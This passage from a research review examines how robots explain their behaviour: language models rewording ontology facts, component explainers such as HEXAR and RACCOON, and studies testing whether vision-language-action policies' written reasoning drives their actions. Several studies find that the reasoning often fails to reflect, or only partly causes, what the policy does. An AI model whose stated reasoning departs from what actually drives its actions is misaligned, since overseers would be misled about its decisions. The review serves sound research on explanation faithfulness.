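Rules then compare the runs in pairs. If run X has a lower cost than run Y, for example, the program infers that X is cheaper. It also determines which runs are typical. For each property, it sorts the n values and finds the shortest range that contains at least a share α of them. With α = 0.68 and 18 runs, that range has to hold

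k = ⌈αn⌉ = ⌈0.68 × 18⌉ = 13

values, where the brackets mean rounding up. A run is typical only if all three of its properties fall within their ranges. "Atypical" therefore means unusual among these 18 runs, and doesn't mean that anything went wrong.

An existing algorithm turns the inferred facts into text. The text is accurate but hard to read, with phrases such as "is cheaper plan than and is shorter plan than". At the highest level of detail, comparisons of two runs averaged 1,789 words, or about 12 minutes of listening. The researchers gave each text to gpt-oss:20b, an open model from OpenAI, and asked it to shorten and simplify the text without changing the meaning. The new versions averaged 132 words, or less than a minute of listening.

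The division of labour is sound, because the rules establish the facts and the language model only rewrites them. But these facts describe how two runs differ and don't explain why. The researchers varied the robot's confidence threshold and the person's order of actions between runs. A higher threshold makes the robot unsure more often, which raises the cost. The threshold was not among the three properties, so an explanation can include run Y's higher cost but omit a setting that may have caused it.

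Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues measured the rewritten texts in three ways, across all 153 pairs of runs. None of the measures can establish faithfulness:

- *Length* is the number of words. A short text may be wrong.
- *Readability* is a score based on the number of words per sentence and syllables per word. It improved from 48 to 85 at the highest level of detail, but a false sentence can score as well as a true one.
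- *Similarity* is the cosine similarity between the word counts of the original and the new version, leaving out very common words. The averages were between 0.71 and 0.87.

The third measure comes closest, since it compares the explanation with its source. However, it ignores word order. "Plan X is faster than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is faster than Plan X" contain the same words, so their similarity is 1, although they contradict each other. A single wrong number in a text of 132 words would also hardly affect the score, while a good paraphrase in simpler words loses points because its vocabulary differs. *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* (2026), a shorter version of the paper, calls the results "semantically faithful", which is a stronger claim than these measures can support. Comparing each statement in the new text with the ontology's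 facts would be a fairer test, and quite feasible, since those facts are already machine-readable.

### How rewording brings errors back

A fact can easily disappear when a language model shortens an explanation. In one example from Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues, the rules had classified run X as typical and run Y as atypical, and the first rewritten version included both facts. When a user asked for something shorter, the model kept every number and the label "typical" for X but dropped "atypical" for Y. For someone deciding whether to investigate run Y, that may have been the most important word. Across all pairs at this level of detail, requests for a shorter version cut the average length from 121 words to 61, while similarity fell only from 0.79 to 0.71.

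Additions are probably worse than omissions, because they can replace the computed reason. These invented rewordings all start from the correct answer about the memory exercise:

| Rewording | What it changes |
|---|---|
| "The user was too frustrated to continue." | Turns a number in the software into a claim about what a person was able to do |
| "The robot stopped because the user kept making mistakes." | Replaces the computed reason with a more familiar one |
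| "The robot stopped to avoid upsetting the user." | Adds a purpose that the decision node doesn't contain |
| "A calmer user would have had another try." | Drops the limit of 0.7, so it seems to cover values that the program didn't test |

Most people would probably prefer any of these to the original. The third might be what the programmer intended when writing the node, but the causal search has no information about that.

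Tailoring an explanation to its listener gives the language model even more freedom. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a system that stores what each user has already learned about a robot and shortens later explanations accordingly. It estimates the probability that the user still remembers a fact as

P = e<sup>−λt</sup>

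where t is the time since the robot last explained it and λ sets how fast people forget. If the user probably remembers, the system asks the language model for less detail, down to a single sentence.

Gebellí and colleagues tested this with simulated questions to a kitchen robot and a hospital robot. They compared a single prompt that both writes the explanation and tailors it to the user with a two-step design, in which one prompt writes a full explanation and a second adapts it. The results depended heavily on which stored facts the system retrieved. When it retrieved everything the user had learned in the past week, the single prompt shortened explanations of unfamiliar topics by 65%, almost as much as those of familiar topics (66%). The model apparently treated any knowledge about the robot as a reason to leave things out. The two-step design with a moderate relevance filter did much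 better, shortening explanations of familiar topics by 39% and of unfamiliar ones by only 3%.

A shorter explanation may be just as faithful, since the missing words may have been padding. But the retrieval step could also suggest a wrong cause. As Gebellí and colleagues note, a robot may fail to pick up an apple because it can't reach it or because it hasn't seen it. Suppose the robot hasn't seen the apple, but the system retrieves the fact that the user knows about its limited reach. Because the model is prompted to refer to what the user already knows where there is a clear connection, it might add, "As I mentioned last week, I can't reach everything on the table". That sentence would be true, but the user would wrongly conclude that the robot failed because it couldn't reach the apple.

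Gebellí and colleagues read a tenth of the explanations and found that they were truthful and gave the right root cause. They attribute this to the input, which they had limited to the root cause and the relevant circumstances. The result is encouraging for the compute-first design because it suggests that a language model usually keeps to a reason it is given. It is weaker evidence for a robot whose software gives the model 37 reasons or a whole day's log. The check was also informal, and they report no error rate.

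The two-step design helps reduce the remaining risk because a person or program can compare the tailored version with the first, full explanation. A program can also reject any sentence that contains a number or variable name that isn't in the formal answer. That would catch a frustration level of 0.9 where the record has 0.8, but not "to avoid upsetting the user", which contains neither. For decisions that matter, such as ending a patient's exercise, it seems safer to state the reason with a template and use the language model only for follow-up questions about what the terms mean.

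## Should one language model explain the whole robot?

A causal search can explain a behaviour tree, but many robots also have parts that no tree describes, such as a speech system or a learned recommender. Someone who asks "Why didn't you bring the cup?" doesn't know which part was responsible.

Developers can give one language model the logs of every component and have it find the relevant lines. Alternatively, a program can first decide which component the question concerns and pass the question to an explainer built for that component. The single model is easier to set up, because developers only need to add a new component's log to the prompt. Choosing a specific explainer keeps out irrelevant data. On the failed cup errand, an explainer for navigation might never receive the battery reading, so it could hardly cite the 78% charge as the reason for the failure. But without that reading,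 it also couldn't identify a low battery as the cause if that had stopped the robot.

### Selecting components for one model

*RACCOON* (Bustamante Gomez, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. A program selects the relevant components, and then one language model answers every question. The details and figures below come from an earlier workshop version, *Grounding Embodied Question-Answering with State Summaries from Existing Robot Modules*. The robot, EDAN, is a wheelchair with a camera, an arm and a hand, for people with physical disabilities.

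The researchers collected 322 example questions and labelled each with one of ten classes. Eight classes stood for components, such as the model of the surroundings or the memory of past actions, and the other two covered unanswerable and harmful questions. RACCOON turns a new question into a vector, as a RAG search does, but compares it with these examples instead of with log lines. A classifier picks the most likely class, and the two nearest examples can add others. Each selected component supplies a short text about its current state, and the language model answers from these texts. When the researchers held out each example question in turn, the selection included the right class for 93.5% of them.

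RACCOON's answers to 63 questions about what the robot could see and do agreed with the robot's internal state 92.1% of the time, compared with 31.7% for a model that had only the camera image. The test favoured RACCOON, because it measured agreement with data that only RACCOON had. If EDAN's object locator misses a microwave in plain view, the test counts "I am unable to locate a microwave" as truthful and "I can see one" as false.

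A second test is more relevant to the choice. When the language model received the texts for all ten classes, it gave fewer truthful answers than with selection and took 9.35 seconds to answer on average, compared with 3.99 seconds. With selection, all 12 answers that the researchers checked were truthful, but that is a very small sample, and one of the researchers did the labelling. Bustamante and colleagues also suspect that their prompt or their compressed copy of the model partly caused the drop in truthful answers without selection, since the same model is usually good at finding a fact in a long text.

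### An explainer for each component

RACCOON mostly answers questions about what the robot perceives, can do or has done. *HEXAR*, a January 2026 paper by Love, Gebellí, Pramanick and colleagues, deals with why something went wrong. Its system, also called HEXAR, gives each of the robot's components its own explainer. The system reads messages that the robot's software already publishes, so developers can add it without changing the components.

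The researchers installed it on a TIAGo in a studio apartment. The robot could drive between rooms, speak, ask people for help and recommend a pizza, and a task planner turned requests into sequences of these skills. To show that HEXAR can combine different techniques, they gave each of the five components a different kind of explainer:

| Component | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model receives the request, the plan, any errors in it and the status of each step |
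| Navigation | A program removes repeated and irrelevant lines from the Nav2 logs, and a language model explains the rest with the help of listed examples |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model finds a change that would have led to success, and a language model rewords the result |
| Speech | A template reports the one failure it covers, an utterance that exceeds the time limit |
| Pizza recommender | LIME, a widely used method, ranks the ingredients by their relevance to the recommendation |

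A selector chooses one of the five in two stages:

1. It looks up the latest plan and the status of each step. If the plan is invalid, it selects the planner's explainer. If a skill failed, it selects the explainer for that skill.
2. If it finds no such fault, a language model reads the person's question and picks the explainer that fits it best.

The selector also passes on the task and its time window, so that the explainer is given the right errand. For the cup, the first stage would find the aborted navigation however the person worded the question. A vector search, by contrast, might miss a relevant laser reading because it doesn't resemble a question about a cup.

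### The TIAGo experiment

The researchers set up 20 situations themselves so that they would know the root causes. For example, they shortened the speech time limit, put obstacles in the robot's way or replaced its plan with a faulty one. Eight situations concerned asking for help, six navigation, four planning, one speech and one pizza. Some, such as a question about the robot's speed during a normal run, involved no failure.

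With three versions of each task instruction, this produced 60 recordings. The researchers asked three questions about each recording, from "What happened?" to more specific ones such as "Why did it take you so long?", so each method produced 180 explanations. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that received all the same logs and parameter values, and with a variant that ran all five explainers and used a language model to merge the results. Every language model in the experiment was phi4, which has 14 billion parameters.

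Three of the researchers labelled the explanations independently, without being told which method had produced each one. They disagreed on about 1% of the labels. They may have been able to recognise a merged answer from its style, but they had little room for favouritism because each label depended on a root cause written down beforehand or on a definite false statement.

| | HEXAR | Single model | All five explainers, merged |
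|---|---|---|---|
| Named the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Contained a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Named the cause with nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Mean time | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

The last two methods were about equally accurate overall, but they failed in different ways. The merged explanations gave the right cause but also something false in about 25% of cases (the first row minus the third), compared with 7% for the single model. The single model more often missed the cause altogether. An engineer who gets a merged answer will probably find the real fault, but may also waste time on an invented one.

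### Where the false statements came from

In one of the 20 situations, the robot was plugged into its charger. HEXAR correctly answered, "I couldn't navigate because the robot is charging, which disables autonomous navigation." The merged answer gave the same cause but falsely added that the plan was also wrong, because the robot had tried to go straight to the living room without first collecting the coffee from the kitchen.

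The error came from running the planner's explainer when the planner had done nothing wrong. The explainer's prompt includes the status of each step, but the person asking presumes that something needs explaining, and the language model has been given the plan to explain. It is then likely to answer that the plan was at fault, much as a language model tends to accept a false premise in a question. The language model that merges the five texts is prompted to keep only relevant information, and a fault in the plan looks relevant.

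The researchers conclude that irrelevant context usually brings in incorrect information. Their breakdown by component suggests a narrower cause for the merged answers. They trace most of the poor results to the planner's explainer, which reported planning problems that did not exist. Merging might do much better if that explainer could report that it had found no fault. The single model did not use the planner's explainer, and the researchers attribute its false statements to irrelevant data from other components, which was included directly in its prompt.

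*NealAI* (Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of extra context more directly. NealAI is a chat assistant that an astronaut on the International Space Station used while commanding four robots in a simulated Martian landscape. It succeeded RACCOON and replaced the trained classifier, which needs labelled examples of every type of question, with a language model that chooses one of five sources of information before it answers.

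Knestel and colleagues tested this choice with and without a description of the current robot and a list of its available actions. With the extra text, accuracy rose from 48% to 74% for questions about specific robot actions. It fell for the other four types of question, for example from 90% to 71% for questions about steering a robot by hand. They think the text biased the model towards questions about actions. Extra context can therefore draw a model towards whatever the context describes, which helps when the question is about the same thing.

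### Where the single model kept up

The single model was competitive with HEXAR on navigation and planning, where HEXAR's explainers are also language models, and on speech and pizza, where the explanations are simple and repetitive. It did much worse on asking for help, where the robot has to detect a person, approach, ask, and confirm that the person has helped. Failures at different stages can look similar from outside, and HEXAR's causal model was better at identifying which condition had caused the failure.

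Asking for help accounted for 8 of the 20 situations, so the overall gap between 93% and 66% depends partly on that mix. The gap would probably be smaller for a robot that mostly drives and rarely asks for help. The result supports using a causal model for complicated skills more than it supports using separate explainers everywhere. A developer could keep one language model and let it call the causal model when necessary, although the experiment did not test this design.

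### When the selector picks the wrong component

HEXAR's selector chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the exception, the robot's plan left out a trip to the living room to deliver a book, and somebody asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?" No skill had failed, so the language model had to choose the explainer, and it picked navigation, presumably because the question was about going somewhere. The navigation explainer answered that it did not have enough information, which is a harmless way to fail. HEXAR's 11 or 12 other inaccurate explanations must have come from the right explainer, so a better selector would hardly improve its score.

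NealAI had far more trouble. Its language model chose the right source for 74% of questions about robot actions and 84% of other questions. When a question about the astronaut's screen went to the wrong source, only 5% of the answers were correct. In one case, the astronaut asked how to realign the overlays on the screen, and NealAI misclassified the question and made up an answer.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because NealAI's model always had to interpret the question, whereas HEXAR's first stage relies on recorded faults. *HEXAR* gives no separate accuracy for the second stage, the part that resembles NealAI. The first stage also ignores the question, a weakness that the experiment was unlikely to reveal. If the robot recommends a pizza and then fails to reach the kitchen during the same task, the selector will choose navigation even if somebody asks about the pizza.

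Relying on recorded faults also biases explanations towards the causes that are easiest to detect. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, applies rules first and passes the failures they can't settle to a language model. For one neural policy, the rules settled 38.1% of 8,470 failed runs. They attributed 44.9% of those to the "mind" side, which includes misremembering an item, and 31.8% to physical action. Among all the failures, the shares were 27.7% and 41.4%, so physical action was the larger category. A misremembered item is easier to detect in the benchmark's records than a motor fault is in video.

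### Two faults at once

Few of HEXAR's situations involved more than one component, and the researchers acknowledge that their explainers depended on each other only to a limited extent. Suppose that on the cup errand the planner had also left out the step "pick up the cup". The selector would stop at the aborted navigation, so the explanation would not mention the missing step. An engineer could then fix the obstacle problem, and the robot would still come back without a cup.

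HEXAR's general design lets a selector choose several explainers, such as those for every failed component, and merge their answers. The TIAGo version doesn't do this. Merging only the answers for components with a recorded failure should prevent most of the invented planning faults, but it would miss the forgotten step, because no component recorded it as a failure.

Two recorded failures may also have a single cause. For example, the help-request skill uses the navigation software, so an obstacle can make both fail. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) addresses this problem in groups of language-model agents rather than robots. It builds a graph of how the agents' steps depend on each other, searches it from the top down for possible errors, and uses counterfactual tests to separate root causes from their consequences. A robot would need a similar map of which components affect each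 other.

Other systems check components in a fixed order. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use this approach for questions about why a wheelchair-mounted robot can't do something. The program checks four things in turn:

1. whether the robot knows this type of object
2. whether the action is in fact available
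3. whether the robot has located the object
4. whether an unmet condition is blocking the action

At each step, a language model matches the person's words to the robot's data, and the explanation is based on the first check that settles the question. When asked why it couldn't grasp "the greenish cup", the robot replied that it had not located a green mug. If something else would also have prevented the grasp, the person would have to ask again to find out.

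*Zetta ζ* (2026), which describes an automated way to diagnose and repair robot software, also names a single layer as the root cause. It first checks whether the success criteria were wrong. Finding one fault at a time is reasonable when somebody can fix it and try again, but it is less suited to a one-off question about yesterday's errand.

### Would a larger model close the gap?

The researchers left a comparison of language models inside HEXAR to future work, so their results don't show how much of HEXAR's advantage depends on phi4. Phi4 is a small model that also did badly at explaining the memory exercise, so it is a weak single-model baseline by 2026 standards. The baseline had all the information that HEXAR used but missed root causes because it interpreted the data badly. A better model may well interpret it correctly.

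Better models would also improve the three HEXAR explainers that use a language model, but those have less room for improvement, so the gap would probably narrow. It might not disappear, because even strong models with the full record often blamed the wrong step in the *AgentHallu* tests.

Speed and privacy also matter. HEXAR ran on a consumer graphics card and answered in under two seconds, and a household may not want to send its robot's logs to a company that runs a much larger model. The case for selection is therefore fairly strong for a small model in the home. Researchers could easily test whether selection helps a large model by replaying the 60 recordings through a current one with and without the selector.

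## Does the written reasoning of a neural robot policy show how it decides?

HEXAR's selector can find an aborted navigation because the navigation software publishes a status for every goal. If a single neural network turned camera images into wheel commands, the selector would have no such status to look up. But some neural policies write text before they move, and this text often reads like the explanation missing from their logs.

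### From an image to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of successful robot tasks.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion parameters. The model converts the camera images and the words of the instruction into tokens, which here are lists of numbers. A stack of layers combines them, and the network outputs a *chunk* of ten actions at once. Each action has seven numbers: three move the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. The robot carries out the chunk, takes new pictures and runs the network again. Some other VLAs produce actions with a separate part called an action expert, which starts with random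 numbers and refines them into a movement.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, write the usual training objective as

L = −Σ log π(a<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>t</sub>, ℓ)

Here o<sub>t</sub> is what the robot observed at time t, ℓ is the instruction, and a<sub>t</sub> is the recorded action. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded actions more probable. The formula has no term for a plan or a reason. The network may well form something like a plan internally, but a developer who wanted to log it would not know which numbers to save.

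Researchers tried to explain such networks before VLAs existed. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict a car's acceleration and change of course from video. The network produced an *attention map*, a set of weights that marks the image regions most likely to have influenced its output. A second network wrote the explanations. In some versions, the researchers aligned the second network's attention with the driving network's map and called the results introspective explanations. In another version, the second network also received the video and the driving network's output, but its attention was not tied to the map. The researchers called those results rationalisations.

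The distinction is a good one, but attention only weakly connects the text to the driving network's decision. It can make the text describe the traffic light that the driving network used rather than a shop sign beside it. It doesn't establish how the network used the light, and the text network learned its wording from people who had watched the videos and supplied their own reasons.

### Text before action

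Some newer VLAs generate a chain of thought before they act. When DeepThinkVLA has to turn on a stove, for example, it first writes that the stove is on the table, that the knob needs turning and that the arm is in position. Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA, writes a single sentence, such as one about stopping for a pedestrian, and then outputs a path.

Unlike a post-hoc explanation, this text exists before the action and is part of the input from which the network computes it. The text can therefore influence the action, but it doesn't have to. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write such a policy as

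π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The policy generates the text z from the observation o, then generates the action a from both z and o. Because the camera images in o are still available at the second step, the policy can compute the action from them without using the text.

Foutter and colleagues call reasoning *functional* if it improves the robot's performance and *faithful* if it reflects how the policy selects its action. Reasoning can improve driving without being faithful. For instance, learning to write about pedestrians may make a network better at detecting them, even if the text it writes doesn't affect braking. The text may also omit what affected the action, as the chains of thought in Turpin and colleagues' experiments omitted the planted cues.

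*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes a driving planner whose written reasoning looked useful but had little influence on its plans. The researchers trained a driving model to write its reasoning, then trained a planner on the input together with that reasoning. The planner scored well, but its performance dropped drastically when they removed the background facts it also received as text. It had evidently learned to depend on those facts, and its reasoning could not replace them.

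Foutter and colleagues looked for a link between better text and better driving in Alpamayo. They compared two saved versions (checkpoints) of the model. One had learned only from annotated demonstrations, and the other had been trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs and receives rewards for good ones. For each of 200 driving scenes, an annotator looked at the image and both checkpoints' texts, then judged whether the texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then calculated which checkpoint's path was closer to the expert driver's, treating the sideways and forward directions separately.

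The later checkpoint's sideways steering improved most reliably in scenes where its text was better, but it also improved where neither text fitted the scene and where the annotator preferred the earlier checkpoint's text. If better reasoning had produced the better driving, the improvement should have appeared mainly in the first group. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, which seems right. The comparison divides 200 scenes into several small groups, and it can show only a correlation because nobody changed the text to see whether the path would change.

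### Two definitions of faithfulness

To make the question testable, Foutter and colleagues divide a driving decision into five stages. One of their examples is a fallen tree that blocks the car's lane:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation (o) | Camera images of the road and the tree |
| Scene description (z<sub>1</sub>) | A tree blocks this lane, and the next lane is clear |
| Justification (z<sub>2</sub>) | The centre line is broken, so the car may cross it to get past |
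| Chosen manoeuvre (z<sub>3</sub>) | Change lane |
| Trajectory (a) | A series of points that leads around the tree |

The policy writes the three middle stages as text, and picks the manoeuvre from a fixed list.

**Faithfulness by intervention** means that if someone overwrites a stage, everything after it must follow from the new value. The formal condition is

p(a | do(z<sub>k</sub> = z<sub>k</sub>′), o, z<sub><k</sub>) = E[p(a | z<sub>3</sub>)]

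Love and colleagues use the same *do* operator in their causal search of behaviour trees. The left side is the probability of a trajectory after someone replaces stage k with z<sub>k</sub>′. The right side is its probability given the manoeuvre alone, averaged over the manoeuvres that the new text leads to. The observation doesn't appear on the right, so the images may influence the trajectory only through the text. If someone changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, even if the images support staying in the lane.

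If this condition is taken literally, no useful driver could meet it, because the words "turn right" don't contain the position of the kerb. In a workable version, the text would determine which manoeuvre the car makes, and the details would come from the images.

**Faithfulness by consistency** requires no overwriting. A judge compares pairs of stages and gives each pair a 1 if the later stage fits the earlier one, or a 0 if it doesn't. There are five pairs:

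1. observation and scene description
2. scene description and justification
3. justification and manoeuvre
4. manoeuvre and trajectory
5. justification and trajectory

The last pair catches a trajectory that fits the name of the manoeuvre but not the reason for it. The score is the product of the five results:

F = R<sub>1</sub> × R<sub>2</sub> × R<sub>3</sub> × R<sub>4</sub> × R<sub>5</sub>

A single 0 makes the whole score 0, so a policy that passed each of the five checks 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59% of the time.

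Foutter and colleagues argue that a policy that is faithful by intervention must also be consistent, because each stage depends only on the one before it. A perfect judge would therefore find that the description fits the images, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the trajectory fits the manoeuvre. The justification can affect the trajectory only through the manoeuvre, so the fifth pair, justification and trajectory, also fits, and F = 1.

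Even a perfect match between the text, the images and the trajectory does not show that the text influenced the decision. Suppose one part of a policy's network computes the trajectory from the images alone, while another part uses the same images to write an accurate text about the tree, the free lane and the need to change lane. The car changes lane, all five pairs fit, and F = 1. If someone then overwrites the manoeuvre in the text with "stop", the car still changes lane, because the text had no part in the decision.

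The argument from intervention to consistency also has a gap, because it assumes that each stage follows *sensibly* from the one before. Suppose a policy mistakes a shadow for a fallen tree, writes that a tree blocks the lane, and brakes because of that text. The text gives the real reason for braking, but it fails the first check because there is no tree, just as there was no obstacle at the glass door. A low consistency score can therefore come from poor perception as well as from unfaithful text.

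### Training a policy to be consistent

Overwriting stages throughout training would be impractical, so Foutter and colleagues trained a policy for consistency. They first built Pinocchio, a *critic* (a model that scores another model's output). They collected driving examples with written reasoning and deliberately introduced contradictions into some of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each of the five pairs as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100 examples, its labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. They then trained a much smaller model on these labels. On 250 new examples, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases) was 87%.

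Next they trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning on about 100,000 scenes from the United States. Apart from a term for correct formatting, the reward was

reward = −(trajectory error) + Σ log c(u, v)

where c(u, v) is Pinocchio's estimate of the probability that a pair of stages is consistent. The logarithm makes clear contradictions expensive. A pair with c = 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a pair with c = 0.1 costs about 2.3.

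Gemini then applied the five checks to about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

| What the reward measured | Passed all five checks | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Trajectory only | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Agreement with expert reasoning, according to a judge model | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Trajectory and Pinocchio's score | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Foutter and colleagues report these results as faithfulness gains of 4% over existing training for reasoning and 18% over training for trajectory alone, both of which are percentage-point differences in the consistency score. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and graded the outcome, so some of the gain may reflect how Gemini judges answers.

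The reward can also fail to make the text faithful, because a policy earns the same reward for making its text and trajectory agree whether it follows the text or gets better at writing text that suits a trajectory it would have chosen anyway. The researchers acknowledge that even a fully consistent policy may compute its actions without using the text.

In their last test, the researchers used Gemini to paint a hazard, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, into 66 of the German scenes. A policy passed if its text and trajectory both responded appropriately and the text attributed the response to the hazard. The Pinocchio-trained policy passed in 7.6% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%, which the researchers report as a 1.6-fold gain in responsiveness.

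With 66 scenes, those percentages amount to about five successes against three, so one scene more or less would change the ratio considerably. The Pinocchio-trained policy's text responded to the hazard in 18.2% of cases and its trajectory in 31.8%. If the two were independent, both would respond in about 5.8% of cases, not far below the observed 7.6%.

This image test is an intervention, unlike the consistency scores and the comparison of 200 scenes. But it changes the image, and a hazard in the image can affect the text and the trajectory separately. Testing whether the trajectory depends on the text requires changing the text while keeping the image fixed.

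### Overwriting the text of driving models

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, ran driving models in a simulator and replaced the text each model had written with the researchers' own. As a control, the researchers fed each model its original text through the same procedure. This changed nothing, so any effect of the replacement text came from the text itself.

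Of the models tested, ORION looked the most faithful before the researchers changed its text. Its text agreed with its acceleration or braking in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. The researchers then took a text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. ORION's predicted progress fell, as one would expect if the text mattered. But it fell by almost the same amount when they shuffled the words into nonsense, and about twice as far when they replaced the text with repetitions of "depicts", a word that appeared in all of ORION's texts on that route.

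| Model | Inserted text | Average change in predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | Its own text from before braking | −0.44 m |
| ORION | The same words in random order | −0.43 m |
| ORION | "depicts", repeated | −0.85 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Text about a pedestrian | −0.35 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Text about a car | −0.39 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Text about accelerating | +0.08 m |

(The ORION figures are for three seconds ahead and the Alpamayo figures for two.)

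ORION resembles the imaginary policy that writes fitting text and ignores what it means, except that ORION's text does affect its actions. If changing the text changes the action, the text was among the causes, but the network may have responded to the words without regard to their meaning. A test of faithfulness by intervention therefore has to include a change that should make no difference, such as a paraphrase, or one that should destroy the meaning, such as shuffling.

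Alpamayo 1.5's driving changed in the direction the text described. After six seconds of driving with the text about a car that wasn't there, it was 20 metres behind a normal run. Nguyen and colleagues warn that these effects are probably upper bounds. Alpamayo was trained on real roads, so the simulator's images differed from its training data, and a model that gets less information from its cameras probably relies more on its text.

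Two other studies found less influence. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the text of four models, including Alpamayo 1.5. For example, they changed "nudge left" because of a truck on the right to "nudge right" because of a truck on the left. They then subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

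effect of meaning = (change in path after the edit) − (change in path after a paraphrase)

If the edit moved a path by 0.5 metres and the paraphrase moved it by 0.4, only 0.1 metres would count. By this measure, changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking out the cameras. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), contradictory texts left Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory unchanged, but the researchers tried this on only one scene.

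*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that written reasoning can matter in ordinary driving. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green, but it was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers inserted text about stopping for the arrow, the car slowed down, and the error of its best predicted path fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02 metres.

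They also built a program that steers the wording while the model writes. A separate network estimates whether the unfinished text will turn out correct and, if that looks unlikely, makes better next words more probable. The rest of Alpamayo stays the same. A judge model rated 90.0% of the texts correct, up from 75.9%. On 300 difficult recorded drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 drives, it fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance, although the car stayed significantly closer to the human driver's path.

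These findings conflict less than they seem to. An effect that is small compared with that of blanking the cameras can still prevent a collision, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the text has less influence when the images show something prominent. Alpamayo 1.5's text therefore seems to have a real but modest influence on its driving, and to matter most when the images leave the choice open. Someone who reads "slowing for the pedestrian" in its log can't tell from the text alone how much the text influenced the driving at that moment.

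### When does a robot arm follow its text?

The disagreement over DeepThinkVLA is even sharper. Trinh and colleagues tested it on ten simulated tabletop tasks set in the same scene, so the picture doesn't reveal which task the robot should do. They swapped object names in the instruction, in the policy's written reasoning or in both. For example, "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box".

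| Instruction | Text before the action | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The policy's own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Generated from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Generated from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the policy received the same kind of pictures and exactly the same wrong instruction. Only the text differed, and the correct text raised success by 47.8 percentage points. The researchers had specified this comparison in advance and predicted that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal. Success was still 38 points below normal, so the instruction, or its conflict with the correct text, still had a strong effect.

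Karnik and colleagues found almost no evidence that the written reasoning affected the same model's success. Over 100 episodes, it succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. None of these differences was statistically significant. Steering the wording raised the accuracy of its statements about its grip from 69.3% to 90.2%, but overall success stayed at about 78%.

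This is probably because Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the policy could get its goal from there and the text added little. Trinh and colleagues removed the goal from both the picture and the instruction, which left the text as the only source. When they swapped objects in the text on other groups of tasks, where the scene shows more of the goal, success fell by only 3 to 6 points. DeepThinkVLA seems to use its text as a second copy of the instruction.

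The text is a much poorer guide to what the arm does next. Karnik and colleagues measured the gripper's movement during the ten actions after every text that mentioned an intention to grasp or release something. The gripper moved as described in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and hardly moved in the rest. Many of the cases without movement may not contradict the text, since an arm that is still approaching a cup shouldn't close its gripper yet. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. After texts about releasing an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

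### Making the action fit the plan

If a policy doesn't reliably do what it has written, a developer can check each action before the robot carries it out. Wu and colleagues propose this in *Do What You Say*. Their policy writes the whole plan, the steps already done and the next step, such as picking up the soup. On familiar tasks, these texts were correct every time, and most failures occurred because the arm did something else, such as grasping the cream cheese. Their method has three steps:

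1. The policy generates several possible sequences of actions for the same written step.
2. A simulation predicts the outcome of each sequence.
3. A vision-language model compares the outcomes with the written step, and the robot carries out the sequence that fits best.

This raised success on familiar tasks by 8%. It did up to 15% better than earlier methods on new combinations of learned skills. The policy itself needed no further training.

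Wu and colleagues define faithfulness as reliably achieving what the text describes. This differs from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, because a robot can do what a plan describes without the plan having caused the action. The checking step partly closes this gap. The text now determines which sequence the robot carries out, so a different text could lead to a different movement, whatever happens inside the policy. Logging the written step, the rejected sequences and their predicted outcomes would make it possible to explain why the robot did not do something else.

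The text still gives only the purpose of a movement, much like the answers that Han, Giger and colleagues took from a behaviour tree. It doesn't explain, for example, why the gripper approached from the left. The method also needs a good prediction of what each sequence would do. In simulated tests, the researchers could get one by running parallel copies of the robot's whole environment, but they couldn't copy a real kitchen exactly.

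### Cutting the reasoning short

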